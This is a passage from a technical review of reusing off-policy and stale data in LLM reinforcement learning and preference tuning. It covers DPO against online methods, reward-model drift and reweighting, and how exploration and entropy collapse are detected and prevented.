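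At equal compute, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher for Llama, and 30 for Qwen3-4B, than that of the strongest baseline, which imitated the stored answers before ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL also reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute used to find the correct answers. On AIME 2025, it raised the Llama model's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3%. Its pass@$k$ lead over the baselines, including LUFFY, generally grew with $k$, so it did more than make the model repeat familiar answers more reliably. The imitation baseline's entropy fell as low as 0.01, while PrefixRL preserved most of the model's entropy.

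PrefixRL needs no saved probabilities, because the old text is part of the prompt. It can therefore use another model's answers without making LUFFY's assumption about their probabilities. Prefixes from Qwen worked about as well for the Llama model as its own prefixes did.

The main drawback is having to find a correct answer to start from. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, finding one takes 1,000 rollouts on average, unless one is already available from an earlier run or another model. Unlike ReMix, PrefixRL also can't reuse complete rollouts to keep trainers busy, because the model still has to write every continuation. But these continuations are shorter than full answers, and the average batch needed less than half as many new tokens as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

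## Reusing old preference data and reward models

Preference data also becomes off-policy as the model changes. A judgement about which of two responses is better stays valid, but it becomes less informative because an earlier policy generated both responses and the current policy may no longer generate either. A team can train the policy directly on the stored pairs, as DPO does, or use them to train a reward model that scores new responses.

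### Direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset

Both approaches usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $y_1$ has a reward 1 higher than $y_2$, people prefer it 73% of the time.

DPO starts from the same kind of KL-penalised objective as OAPL, but with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of the behaviour policy. The best policy for that objective satisfies $r(y)=\beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$ plus a constant for each prompt, so every policy implies a reward for each response. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives the DPO loss:

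$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Training needs no separate reward model.

The loss depends only on how the two responses in a pair compare with each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the data contains one comparison between the first two, and $\beta=0.1$:

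| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (preferred) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Response 2 (rejected) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Response 3 (never compared) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.13 | 2.49 |

Both policies favour response 1 over response 2 by three to one, so they have the same loss. But policy 2 nearly always writes response 3, which nobody has judged.

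*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves that a small error can have this effect. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference model never writes response 3, so the best policy doesn't either. If DPO's implied reward is 0.1 too low for the other two responses and $\beta=0.1$, each gets only $e^{-1}\approx37\%$ of its ideal probability. The remaining 63% has to go to response 3, which makes the KL divergence infinite. In a real language model it would be very large but finite, because these models give every response some probability.

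Whether this does harm depends on how the model generalises. In one simulation, DPO was trained on 10,000 comparisons covering half of 500 unrelated responses. Training raised the average probability of the other half, even though those responses could have been arbitrarily bad. In another simulation, 100 responses shared 16 underlying features, and the comparisons covered 50 of the responses. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which appeared in no comparison.

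### Why online methods need less coverage

*Coverage* measures how well the data represents the responses a policy might write. If the reference model generated the data, a policy's coverage constant is

$$C=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and a lower value means better coverage. In the example, a policy that always wrote response 3 would have a constant of 1/0.04 = 25. If its KL divergence from the reference could be at most 0.13, it could raise response 3 to about 17%, for a constant of only 4.3.

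Song, Swamy and colleagues show that DPO needs a limit on $C$ for every policy, while online methods need one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Online methods calculate the KL penalty on the current policy's responses. If the policy starts generating response 3, that response appears in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO also has a $\beta$, but it applies only to the stored pairs.

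*Hybrid Preference Optimization* (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh responses, which need no labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8B model's win rate against human-written summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. At 1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the lack of this penalty doesn't explain all of DPO's disadvantage.

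### Offline and online training compared

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two kinds of algorithm on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In place of human judges, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the stored pairs and later measured the quality of the trained policies. Researchers often call such a stand-in a *gold* model.

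Offline training used the stored pairs directly. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to judge fresh responses from the policy. Both methods used policies of 770 million parameters and the same loss, from IPO, a close relative of DPO. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although the researchers tuned only the offline runs extensively. The online policy received no extra judgements from the gold model, so its advantage came from training on its own responses.

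To test whether better coverage explains online training's advantage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The shuffled data covered exactly the same responses as the online run, yet on three of the four datasets it hardly improved on ordinary offline training. On the fourth, general chat, it came close to online performance. Light shuffling did little harm, so it seems the data only needs to be roughly on-policy.

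High-quality responses didn't close the gap either. Training the original model offline on new pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, improved it only slightly. Pairs from a model close to the starting policy worked better. For direct training on stored pairs, how well the pairs match the policy therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the responses.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) studies several fine-tuning methods and groups on-policy sampling with "negative gradients", which lower the probability of rejected responses. Both are *mode-seeking*, meaning they can quickly concentrate probability on some good responses instead of spreading it over all of them.

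*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) refines the coverage explanation by accounting for how coverage changes during training. Each round of online DPO brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch of responses covers the target better and makes the next update more accurate. In offline DPO, coverage stays the same throughout training.

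In their simplified model, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Online DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target is from the starting policy. (Kim and colleagues define $C$ slightly differently, using features of the responses.) With $C=1000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, offline DPO needs 100,000 comparisons and online DPO needs about 4,900, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

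These savings assume an accurate judge for every new batch, which Tang and colleagues' online runs didn't have. The theory also doesn't explain their shuffling result. It uses simplified policies for which the DPO loss has a single minimum, so the order of the pairs doesn't affect the final policy, as it can with neural networks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round, which supports the theory's main prediction.

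Results are less uniform in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which compared DPO with online training on TL;DR. PPO beat DPO by 62.9% to 43.7% with a 1B Pythia model and by 80.5% to 76.1% with a 1.5B Qwen model. But DPO beat PPO by 64.8% to 47.3% at 2.8B, and beat GRPO by 70.3% to 64.9% at 6.9B. The results for the two larger models come from single runs with few baselines, so they don't establish that DPO improves with scale. DPO also did better when preference data was scarce.

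### How stale the responses can be

Online training doesn't require perfectly fresh responses. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Asynchronous RLHF* by training a 410-million-parameter model on TL;DR for 256 updates. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model fitted to preferences.) They generated $N$ minibatches at once, with $N$ between 1 and 64, and made one update on each.

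PPO's win rate was similar for $N=1$ and $N=2$, then fell as $N$ rose. Online DPO worked much better on stale data and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Using two responses per prompt doesn't fully explain this, because imitating the better of two responses worked badly on stale data. The researchers suggest that online DPO does better because it contrasts the two responses, which fits the argument about negative gradients. Making the policy larger also reduced the harm from stale data, but making the reward model larger didn't.

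Trained on responses one update old, an 8B chatbot reached the same 57.2% win rate as with synchronous training, in 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1B model trained asynchronously scored 52.6% after 129 minutes, while the synchronous version scored 52.2% after 218 minutes.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3 and ProRL used asynchronous off-policy training, and that a maximum lag of eight worked best in its own tests. However, online DPO is no longer the only robust choice. OAPL, from Ritter and colleagues, also tolerates very old data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) proposes another loss for varied replay buffers and tests it on preference tuning and mathematics.

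### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps improving the measured objective while real quality falls. DPO's loss is only a proxy for what people want, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the win rates of both offline and online policies rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point.

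The DPO loss and the policy's accuracy on stored pairs are poor guides to when to stop training. The offline policies learned to identify the preferred response in 60–70% of stored pairs, while the online policies stayed below about 50% but wrote better responses. Training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses, especially offline. This can be harmful, as with policy 2 in the earlier example, but the probability may also move to better responses.

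More passes over the same pairs make the problem worse. When Song, Swamy and colleagues trained a 2.8B model for five epochs, DPO drifted much further from the reference model than HyPO did. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO got worse with longer training, so they report its results after 100,000 samples and PPO's after 300,000. A team using DPO should therefore decide when to stop training by judging new responses from the model.

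*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) notes that its online and offline remedies look like opposites. Its online objective favours plausible reward functions under which the policy would score well, which encourages exploration. If the policy tries a bad response, new feedback can correct the mistake. Offline training has to be cautious about responses its fixed dataset doesn't cover, because no new feedback will arrive to correct mistakes.

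### Reward models trained on outdated responses

A reward model can also be accurate on old responses and wrong on new ones. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 150 words and shorter ones beyond that. If an early policy wrote summaries of 50 to 150 words, a simple reward model trained on those summaries could learn that longer is always better. It would rank the old summaries correctly but reward a later policy for writing 400 words.

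Tang and colleagues measured this kind of decline, finding that their smaller preference model agreed with the gold model less and less often about the online policy's new responses as the policy moved away from the original pairs. More old data can't fully solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to old responses generally differs from the best fit to new ones, even with unlimited data.

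One remedy is to keep adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method called DIAL, which does this for a reward model trained on old preferences. PPO learned faster and did better on a separate test set with DIAL than with a fixed reward model.

### Training on all past preferences or only the latest

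In *iterated RLHF*, a team collects new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways to handle preferences from previous rounds. The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters, a reward model with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. They ran for four rounds, each adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and most methods had eight runs.

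Training each new reward model on all past preferences worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the latest round's preferences did worse, and so did training on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. But every iterated method did much better than a single round, where the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200.

The full pool had four times as much data by the last round, so its lead doesn't show that old preferences are as useful as new ones. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test of age. It did slightly better than the latest round alone, even though about three quarters of its data was older, so the old comparisons were at least worth keeping. Most of the full pool's advantage probably came from having more data.

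Training reward models on pooled data takes more compute. If rounds are equal in size, training on all the data so far in each of four rounds processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds' worth of data, compared with four when using only the latest round. Averaging the reward models from previous rounds avoids this extra training, but at 70 million parameters it did no better than using the newest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, combining their scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

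Old policies were harder to reuse than old preferences. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the latest policy, the model often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Most methods gained little after three rounds.

The reference model also matters when training lasts several rounds. Kim and colleagues show that if each round measures KL divergence from the previous policy and applies the full reward again, the reward's effect on the policy compounds. Suppose two responses start equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$. After one round, the best policy makes the higher-reward response $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other. After four rounds, it is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely. Keeping the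 original reference prevents this compounding, as does starting each new round by subtracting the reward that the policy already implies.

### Reweighting old preferences

Importance weights can shift a reward model's attention towards stored pairs that resemble the current policy's responses. For a pair from behaviour policy $\mu$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\mu(y^+)\,\mu(y^-)}$$

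The probability of the judgement cancels out of the weight for a preference pair, because people's preferences don't depend on which policy wrote the responses. The weight is the product of the two whole-response ratios, so it gets noisy faster than the weight for a single response. If drift has halved the effective sample size for single responses, it has cut the effective sample size for independently sampled pairs to a quarter or less.

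Ackermann and colleagues use these weights in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). They train the policy, refit the reward model to the original pairs with new weights, and repeat, without collecting new labels. Compared with PPO, three stages of OCRM raised the win rate on TL;DR from 62.9% to 73.6% for the 1B Pythia model and from 80.5% to 89.6% for the 1.5B Qwen model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

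The weights themselves may have contributed little. To control noise, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, after a milder adjustment. A pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.986, so the new reward model trains on almost the same data as the old one. OCRM also measures KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the original model, and an ablation on the 1B model suggests that this matters more:

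| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

The new reference alone gives about two thirds of the three-stage gain. These are single runs, and other two-stage runs with different weight settings scored between 70.0% and 74.4%, so the gap between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance. Weakening the original KL penalty helped PPO but didn't match OCRM. The new reference's success is consistent with Kim and colleagues' warning, because OCRM used only two or three stages here and compounding gets worse with each round.

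Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) applies a similar idea directly to DPO. It weights each pair by its probability under the current policy, but doesn't divide by the behaviour policy's probability. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, WPO beat DPO by 3.3 points on TL;DR with the 1B model, but did slightly worse than DPO on both chatbot tests.

### When to keep, reweight, relabel or discard

By default, a team should keep old preferences for training the reward model, as long as the standard for judging responses hasn't changed. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that old comparisons narrow down which responses are worth exploring, so new feedback can focus on what the old comparisons don't cover. If retraining on everything becomes too expensive, it is reasonable to train on a sample of preferences from all rounds instead.

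To check whether the old data is still enough, the team could label 400 pairs from the current policy and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on held-out old pairs. If the true accuracy is around 70%, the standard error on 400 pairs is about 2.3 points, so a ten-point drop would be clear evidence of a problem. The team would then need new comparisons. Kim and colleagues' theory suggests collecting most of them early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

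Reweighting is worth trying when new labels are too expensive and the team saved the behaviour policy's probabilities. It can only emphasise responses already in the data. For example, if no stored summary exceeds 150 words, reweighting will not help the reward model learn how people judge 400-word summaries. A team should compare the result with an unweighted run that uses the same KL reference.

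Relabelling makes sense when the judgements are out of date but the responses are still relevant, for example after new guidelines start to favour concise answers. A stronger judge can compare the stored responses again without generating new ones, just as a repaired grader can re-score stored rollouts. The team should then retrain the reward model, because the old one still reflects the previous guidelines.

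Old preference data is worth discarding if it contradicts the current standard and would cost more to relabel than to replace. Teams training a policy directly with DPO can also discard pairs of responses that the starting policy would be very unlikely to generate, even if the pairs are correctly labelled and still useful for training the reward model.

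## Detecting and preventing exploration collapse

Exploration collapse builds on itself because the model mostly samples responses that already have a high probability, and training tends to make those responses even likelier. Old data can slow or speed up this narrowing, depending on which rollouts a team reuses and how they enter the loss.

### Why policy-gradient training narrows a policy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate the change in entropy from one update to a covariance:

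$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A(a)$ is the advantage of choosing token $a$. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely score better than average, and rises when unlikely tokens do.

Suppose the model continues a sentence with "so" 80% of the time and "but" 20% of the time. If 60% of the "so" responses and 35% of the "but" responses are correct, the average is 55% and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.20. The covariance is +0.055, so entropy falls. With the two success rates swapped, the advantages are −0.05 and +0.20, the covariance is −0.055, and entropy rises.

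The formula is a first-order approximation that assumes each token's score can be adjusted independently. It also assumes the natural policy gradient, which few language-model developers use. For the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$, but the signs in this example stay the same.

To check the ordinary version, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on-policy and treated each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance started large and shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's favoured answers are more often right.

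Most of the narrowing in exploration happens early in training. Averaged over 11 models trained for 2,400 updates, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 updates. Without measures to control entropy $H$, accuracy $R$ followed the curve $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. On this curve, accuracy can't exceed $b-a$, the value at zero entropy.

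In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held entropy near its starting level and accuracy still improved, so the curve doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general.

### Why accuracy can hide the loss

Imagine a test of two problems, each of which the model solves 20% of the time. Pass@1 is 0.20, and pass@16 is $1-0.8^{16}\approx0.97$. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second:

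| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Accuracy has more than doubled, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. It may not regain that ability, because GRPO has no success to reinforce when every attempt fails.

This also happens in real training runs. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. GRPO raised average pass@1, but in 15 of 18 comparisons it lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 below the base model's. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32. GSM8K is fairly easy, and such losses were less common after training on harder problems.

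The model's confidence doesn't reveal the loss either. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model with GRPO and found that token probabilities moved towards 1 in both correct and incorrect answers.

### What happens with more updates per batch

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on batches of 256 prompts, with 16 responses to each. They split each batch into one, two or four minibatches and made one update on each. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per problem:

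| Updates per batch | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
| 2 | 44.8% | 73.2% | 0.023 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |

More updates made entropy fall faster and raised the training reward. Mean test accuracy rose by less than a point, while pass@64 fell by three points.

Mean accuracy was stable when averaged across the tests, but it changed a lot on individual tests. Between one and four updates, it rose by 11 points on AMC 2023 and fell by 6 on MATH-500. Pass@64 fell by 6 points on MATH-500 and 9 on Minerva, the two largest tests, so the fall in average pass@64 doesn't depend on just a few problems.

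These results seem to conflict with the finding by Arnal and colleagues that a replay buffer preserves entropy. They also have to fit with a method called UEC-RL, which uses replay to *lower* entropy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*. The three experiments reuse data in different ways:

| | Updates per batch | Replay buffer | UEC-RL |
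|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer reuses | Nothing, since each rollout serves once | Whole rollouts, drawn at random | Recent successes |
| Age of the data | At most 3 updates | Up to the buffer's full length | As recent as possible |
| Failures | Kept | Kept in the basic version | Left out |
| Effect on entropy | Faster fall | Slower fall | Deliberate reduction |

#### The number of updates

The four-update run makes four times as many updates on the same number of rollouts, so the policy can move further per batch. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a looser upper clipping limit, under which entropy rises during training, and extra updates made it rise faster. The number of updates therefore seems to determine how fast entropy changes, while the clipping limits help determine whether it rises or falls.

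#### The age of the data and clipping

Old rollouts can counteract narrowing because they come from a policy that hadn't narrowed as much. Suppose an earlier policy chose "so" and "but" equally often, and the current one chooses "so" 80% of the time. With ordinary clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, replaying the old rollouts has these effects:

| Replayed token | Importance ratio | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
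|---|---|---|---|
| "so" (0.50 → 0.80) | 1.6 | Clipping removes the gradient | Probability falls, entropy rises |
| "but" (0.50 → 0.20) | 0.4 | Probability rises, entropy rises | Clipping removes the gradient |

Every gradient that is not clipped moves the policy back towards the older, more varied one. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the data is at most three updates old, so most ratios stay within the clipping limits and this effect is weak.

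Replay without importance ratios can have a similar effect. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all tokens have the same advantage, their expected effects on entropy cancel out when the current policy generates them. The effects needn't cancel if an older policy generated the tokens. In the example, half of the replayed tokens are "but", so rewarding all of them equally raises entropy on average. Exact importance weights would make the effects cancel again and remove this benefit.

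Clipping can also limit variety. If the probability of a token in a correct response has risen from 0.02 to 0.05, clipping stops a further rise that would increase entropy. The net effect depends on which kind of token is more common.

#### Replaying only successes

According to a rule from Wang, Xie and colleagues, raising one token's score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is below. In the 80:20 case, the entropy $H$ is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.61, so rewarding "so" (probability 0.8) lowers entropy and rewarding "but" (0.2) raises it.

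Replaying successes can therefore broaden or narrow the policy. UEC-RL replays successes to restrain entropy, while EFRame, which Yang and colleagues describe, replays high-advantage rollouts from difficult prompts to maintain it. Replaying an unlikely success broadens the policy at first, then narrows it once repeated updates have made that success likely.

One of UEC-RL's theorems states that if an update has raised a successful response's probability, repeating the update lowers entropy. This is not always true in the first stage, when the response is still rare. For example, if the probability of one of two possible tokens rises from 1% to 2% and then to 3%, entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.098 and then to 0.135. The experiments still support the method's practical claim, since replaying more successes did lower entropy.

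These differences are enough to reconcile the findings, but they don't prove that age and clipping caused Arnal and colleagues' result. Replay also slowed learning per update in their runs, and a policy that has learned less has usually lost less entropy. Comparing runs at equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations, as would varying the age limit, the clipping and the share of failures one at a time on the same model.

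### Comparing the remedies

Jin and colleagues also tested several remedies on the same model and data:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 20.4% | 68.4% | – |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Wider upper clipping | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
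| Reweighted positive advantages | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.197 |

One update per batch, the simplest option, scored higher on pass@64 than all the remedies except the two that target high-covariance tokens. Differences of a point or less in this table are too small to rank methods.

#### Staying on-policy

Making only one update per batch slows the narrowing of exploration but doesn't stop it, and Cui and colleagues' on-policy run lost entropy throughout. The main drawback of single updates is that the model learns more slowly from each batch. They also rule out most reuse of old data, so they suit teams whose generation takes little compute.

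#### Wider upper clipping

DAPO introduced *clip-higher*, which raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. The ordinary limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens, a problem that M2PO also addresses for stale data.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they loosened the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72, final entropy was 0.016 and pass@64 was 67.8%, slightly below the base model's.

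The benefits of clip-higher vary between studies. In Cui and colleagues' tests on seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by only 0.2 points for a 7B model and 1.4 points for a 32B model. It helped early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy declined. *LORE* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared clip-higher with on-policy training and an entropy bonus for a model that judges search results on Alibaba's shopping sites, and found that clip-higher worked best.

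#### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. The right coefficient is hard to find. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't beat the other methods. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, 0.001 reduced the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb steadily late in training.

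An adaptive entropy bonus removes the need to choose a fixed coefficient. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a target, and its coefficient grows while entropy stays below that target. The run in the table used the model's entropy before training as the target. With a lower target of 0.2, mean accuracy was 43.1%, so the target also needs tuning.

Other ways of encouraging uncertainty have been less successful. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty towards the reference model kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

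#### Limiting the tokens that narrow the policy most

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, calculate each token's contribution to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a few tokens with high contributions, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest contributions.

Acting on very few tokens can be enough because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. Those few tokens added about 0.006 to the overall average, which would have been negative without them.

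KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B model. On Geometry3K, however, Wang, Wei and colleagues measured a lower score for KL-Cov (47.1%) than for GRPO (50.8%).

#### Reweighting positive advantages

Training on successes causes most of the narrowing, because it raises the probability of tokens that the model samples often. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, final entropy was 0.015 and pass@64 was 67.7%. With only zero or negative advantages, entropy was 0.884 and pass@64 was 73.5%, but mean accuracy was just 42.7%.

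Their method therefore keeps both kinds of token and adjusts the weight on positive advantages. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise, staying between 0 and 1. This gave the highest mean accuracy of their runs. Removing the gradient from a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens did nearly as well, with 44.9% mean accuracy and 73.1% pass@64.

#### Dropping likely successes

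Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, apply the same idea to whole rollouts. They estimate how much each rollout changes entropy:

$$h_i=\frac{A_i}{G}(s_i-\bar s)$$

Here $s_i$ is the rollout's average negative log-probability per token, $\bar s$ is the group's mean and $G$ is the group size. Take a group of four:

| Rollout | Advantage | $s_i$ | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely success | +1 | 0.2 | −0.075 |
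| Unlikely success | +1 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| Typical failure | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unlikely failure | −1 | 0.7 | −0.050 |

The contributions sum to −0.10, so training on the full group would lower entropy. The algorithm removes the rollouts with the most negative contributions until the sum is no longer negative. Here, it removes the likely success and the unlikely failure. It then puts failures back, so only the likely success remains excluded.

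The remaining advantages no longer average to zero, so the algorithm subtracts their probability-weighted average. In the example, this gives the remaining success an advantage of +1.34 and each failure −0.66.

Across three models and ten benchmarks, GRPODropout beat GRPO by 1.55 points on average while using 12.1% fewer rollouts in its updates. Its final entropy on held-out prompts was about 3.6 times GRPO's. The method doesn't reduce generation, because the model has to generate each rollout before the algorithm can discard it.

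The same calculation could help a team decide which successes to replay. ExGRPO does the opposite by replaying the stored answer the model is most certain of, which may be why its entropy fell sharply without policy shaping. ExGRPO's weak result at a 75% replay share suggests that replaying too much can also reduce exploration.

### When entropy rises too far

Too much entropy can be as harmful as too little. An entropy bonus rewards any uncertainty, including uncertainty among useless tokens. Suppose the model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability evenly onto 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Entropy rises from 0 to 0.17 nats, about the same as if the model had given 4% to one sensible alternative. If this happened at every step, a 1,000-token response would contain about ten irrelevant tokens.

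UEC-RL is designed to keep entropy from falling or rising too far. When every attempt at a prompt fails, it samples a larger group at a higher temperature and keeps only the successes. Every few steps, it replays recent successes to limit the rise in entropy.

On Geometry3K, UEC-RL reached 55.4% accuracy and GRPO reached 50.8%. The paper reports a 37.9% relative improvement, which compares the two methods' gains over the untrained model's 38.4%. Removing the extra exploration lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. Without replay, entropy grew too high, rewards became unstable, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points. Moderate entropy gave the best results, around 0.5 in some cases, but the best level varied by task.

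### What low entropy does not prove

Low entropy doesn't prove that a model has stopped improving or lost the ability to solve problems. One of Jin and colleagues' runs with Entropy-Adv, a method that adds an entropy term to the advantages, finished with an entropy of 0.017 but had the second-highest mean accuracy of all their runs, 45.5%. Its pass@64 was 71.0%, close to that of GRPO with four updates.

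The relation between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. In Jin and colleagues' training runs on mathematics, the rank correlation between the two was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

Average token entropy can also miss important variety. Suppose a model chooses between two solution methods with equal probability at one token, then writes the other 999 tokens with certainty. The average entropy is 0.69/1,000, or about 0.0007, even though the model produces two different solutions.

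A model can have high entropy without producing useful variety. The base model's average pass@64 across the coding and instruction-following benchmarks was 55.3%. GRPO with one update per batch scored 53.2%, clip-higher scored 49.3%, and training without positive advantages scored 44.3% despite having the highest entropy.

### A monitoring procedure

A team can detect exploration collapse by tracking which problems the model can still solve, and use entropy to help explain the changes:

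1. Before training, sample 64 answers to each of about 200 held-out problems. Keep the problems, temperature and length limit the same in later tests.
2. Calculate pass@1 and pass@16. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 2 correct answers out of 64, pass@16 is 0.44.
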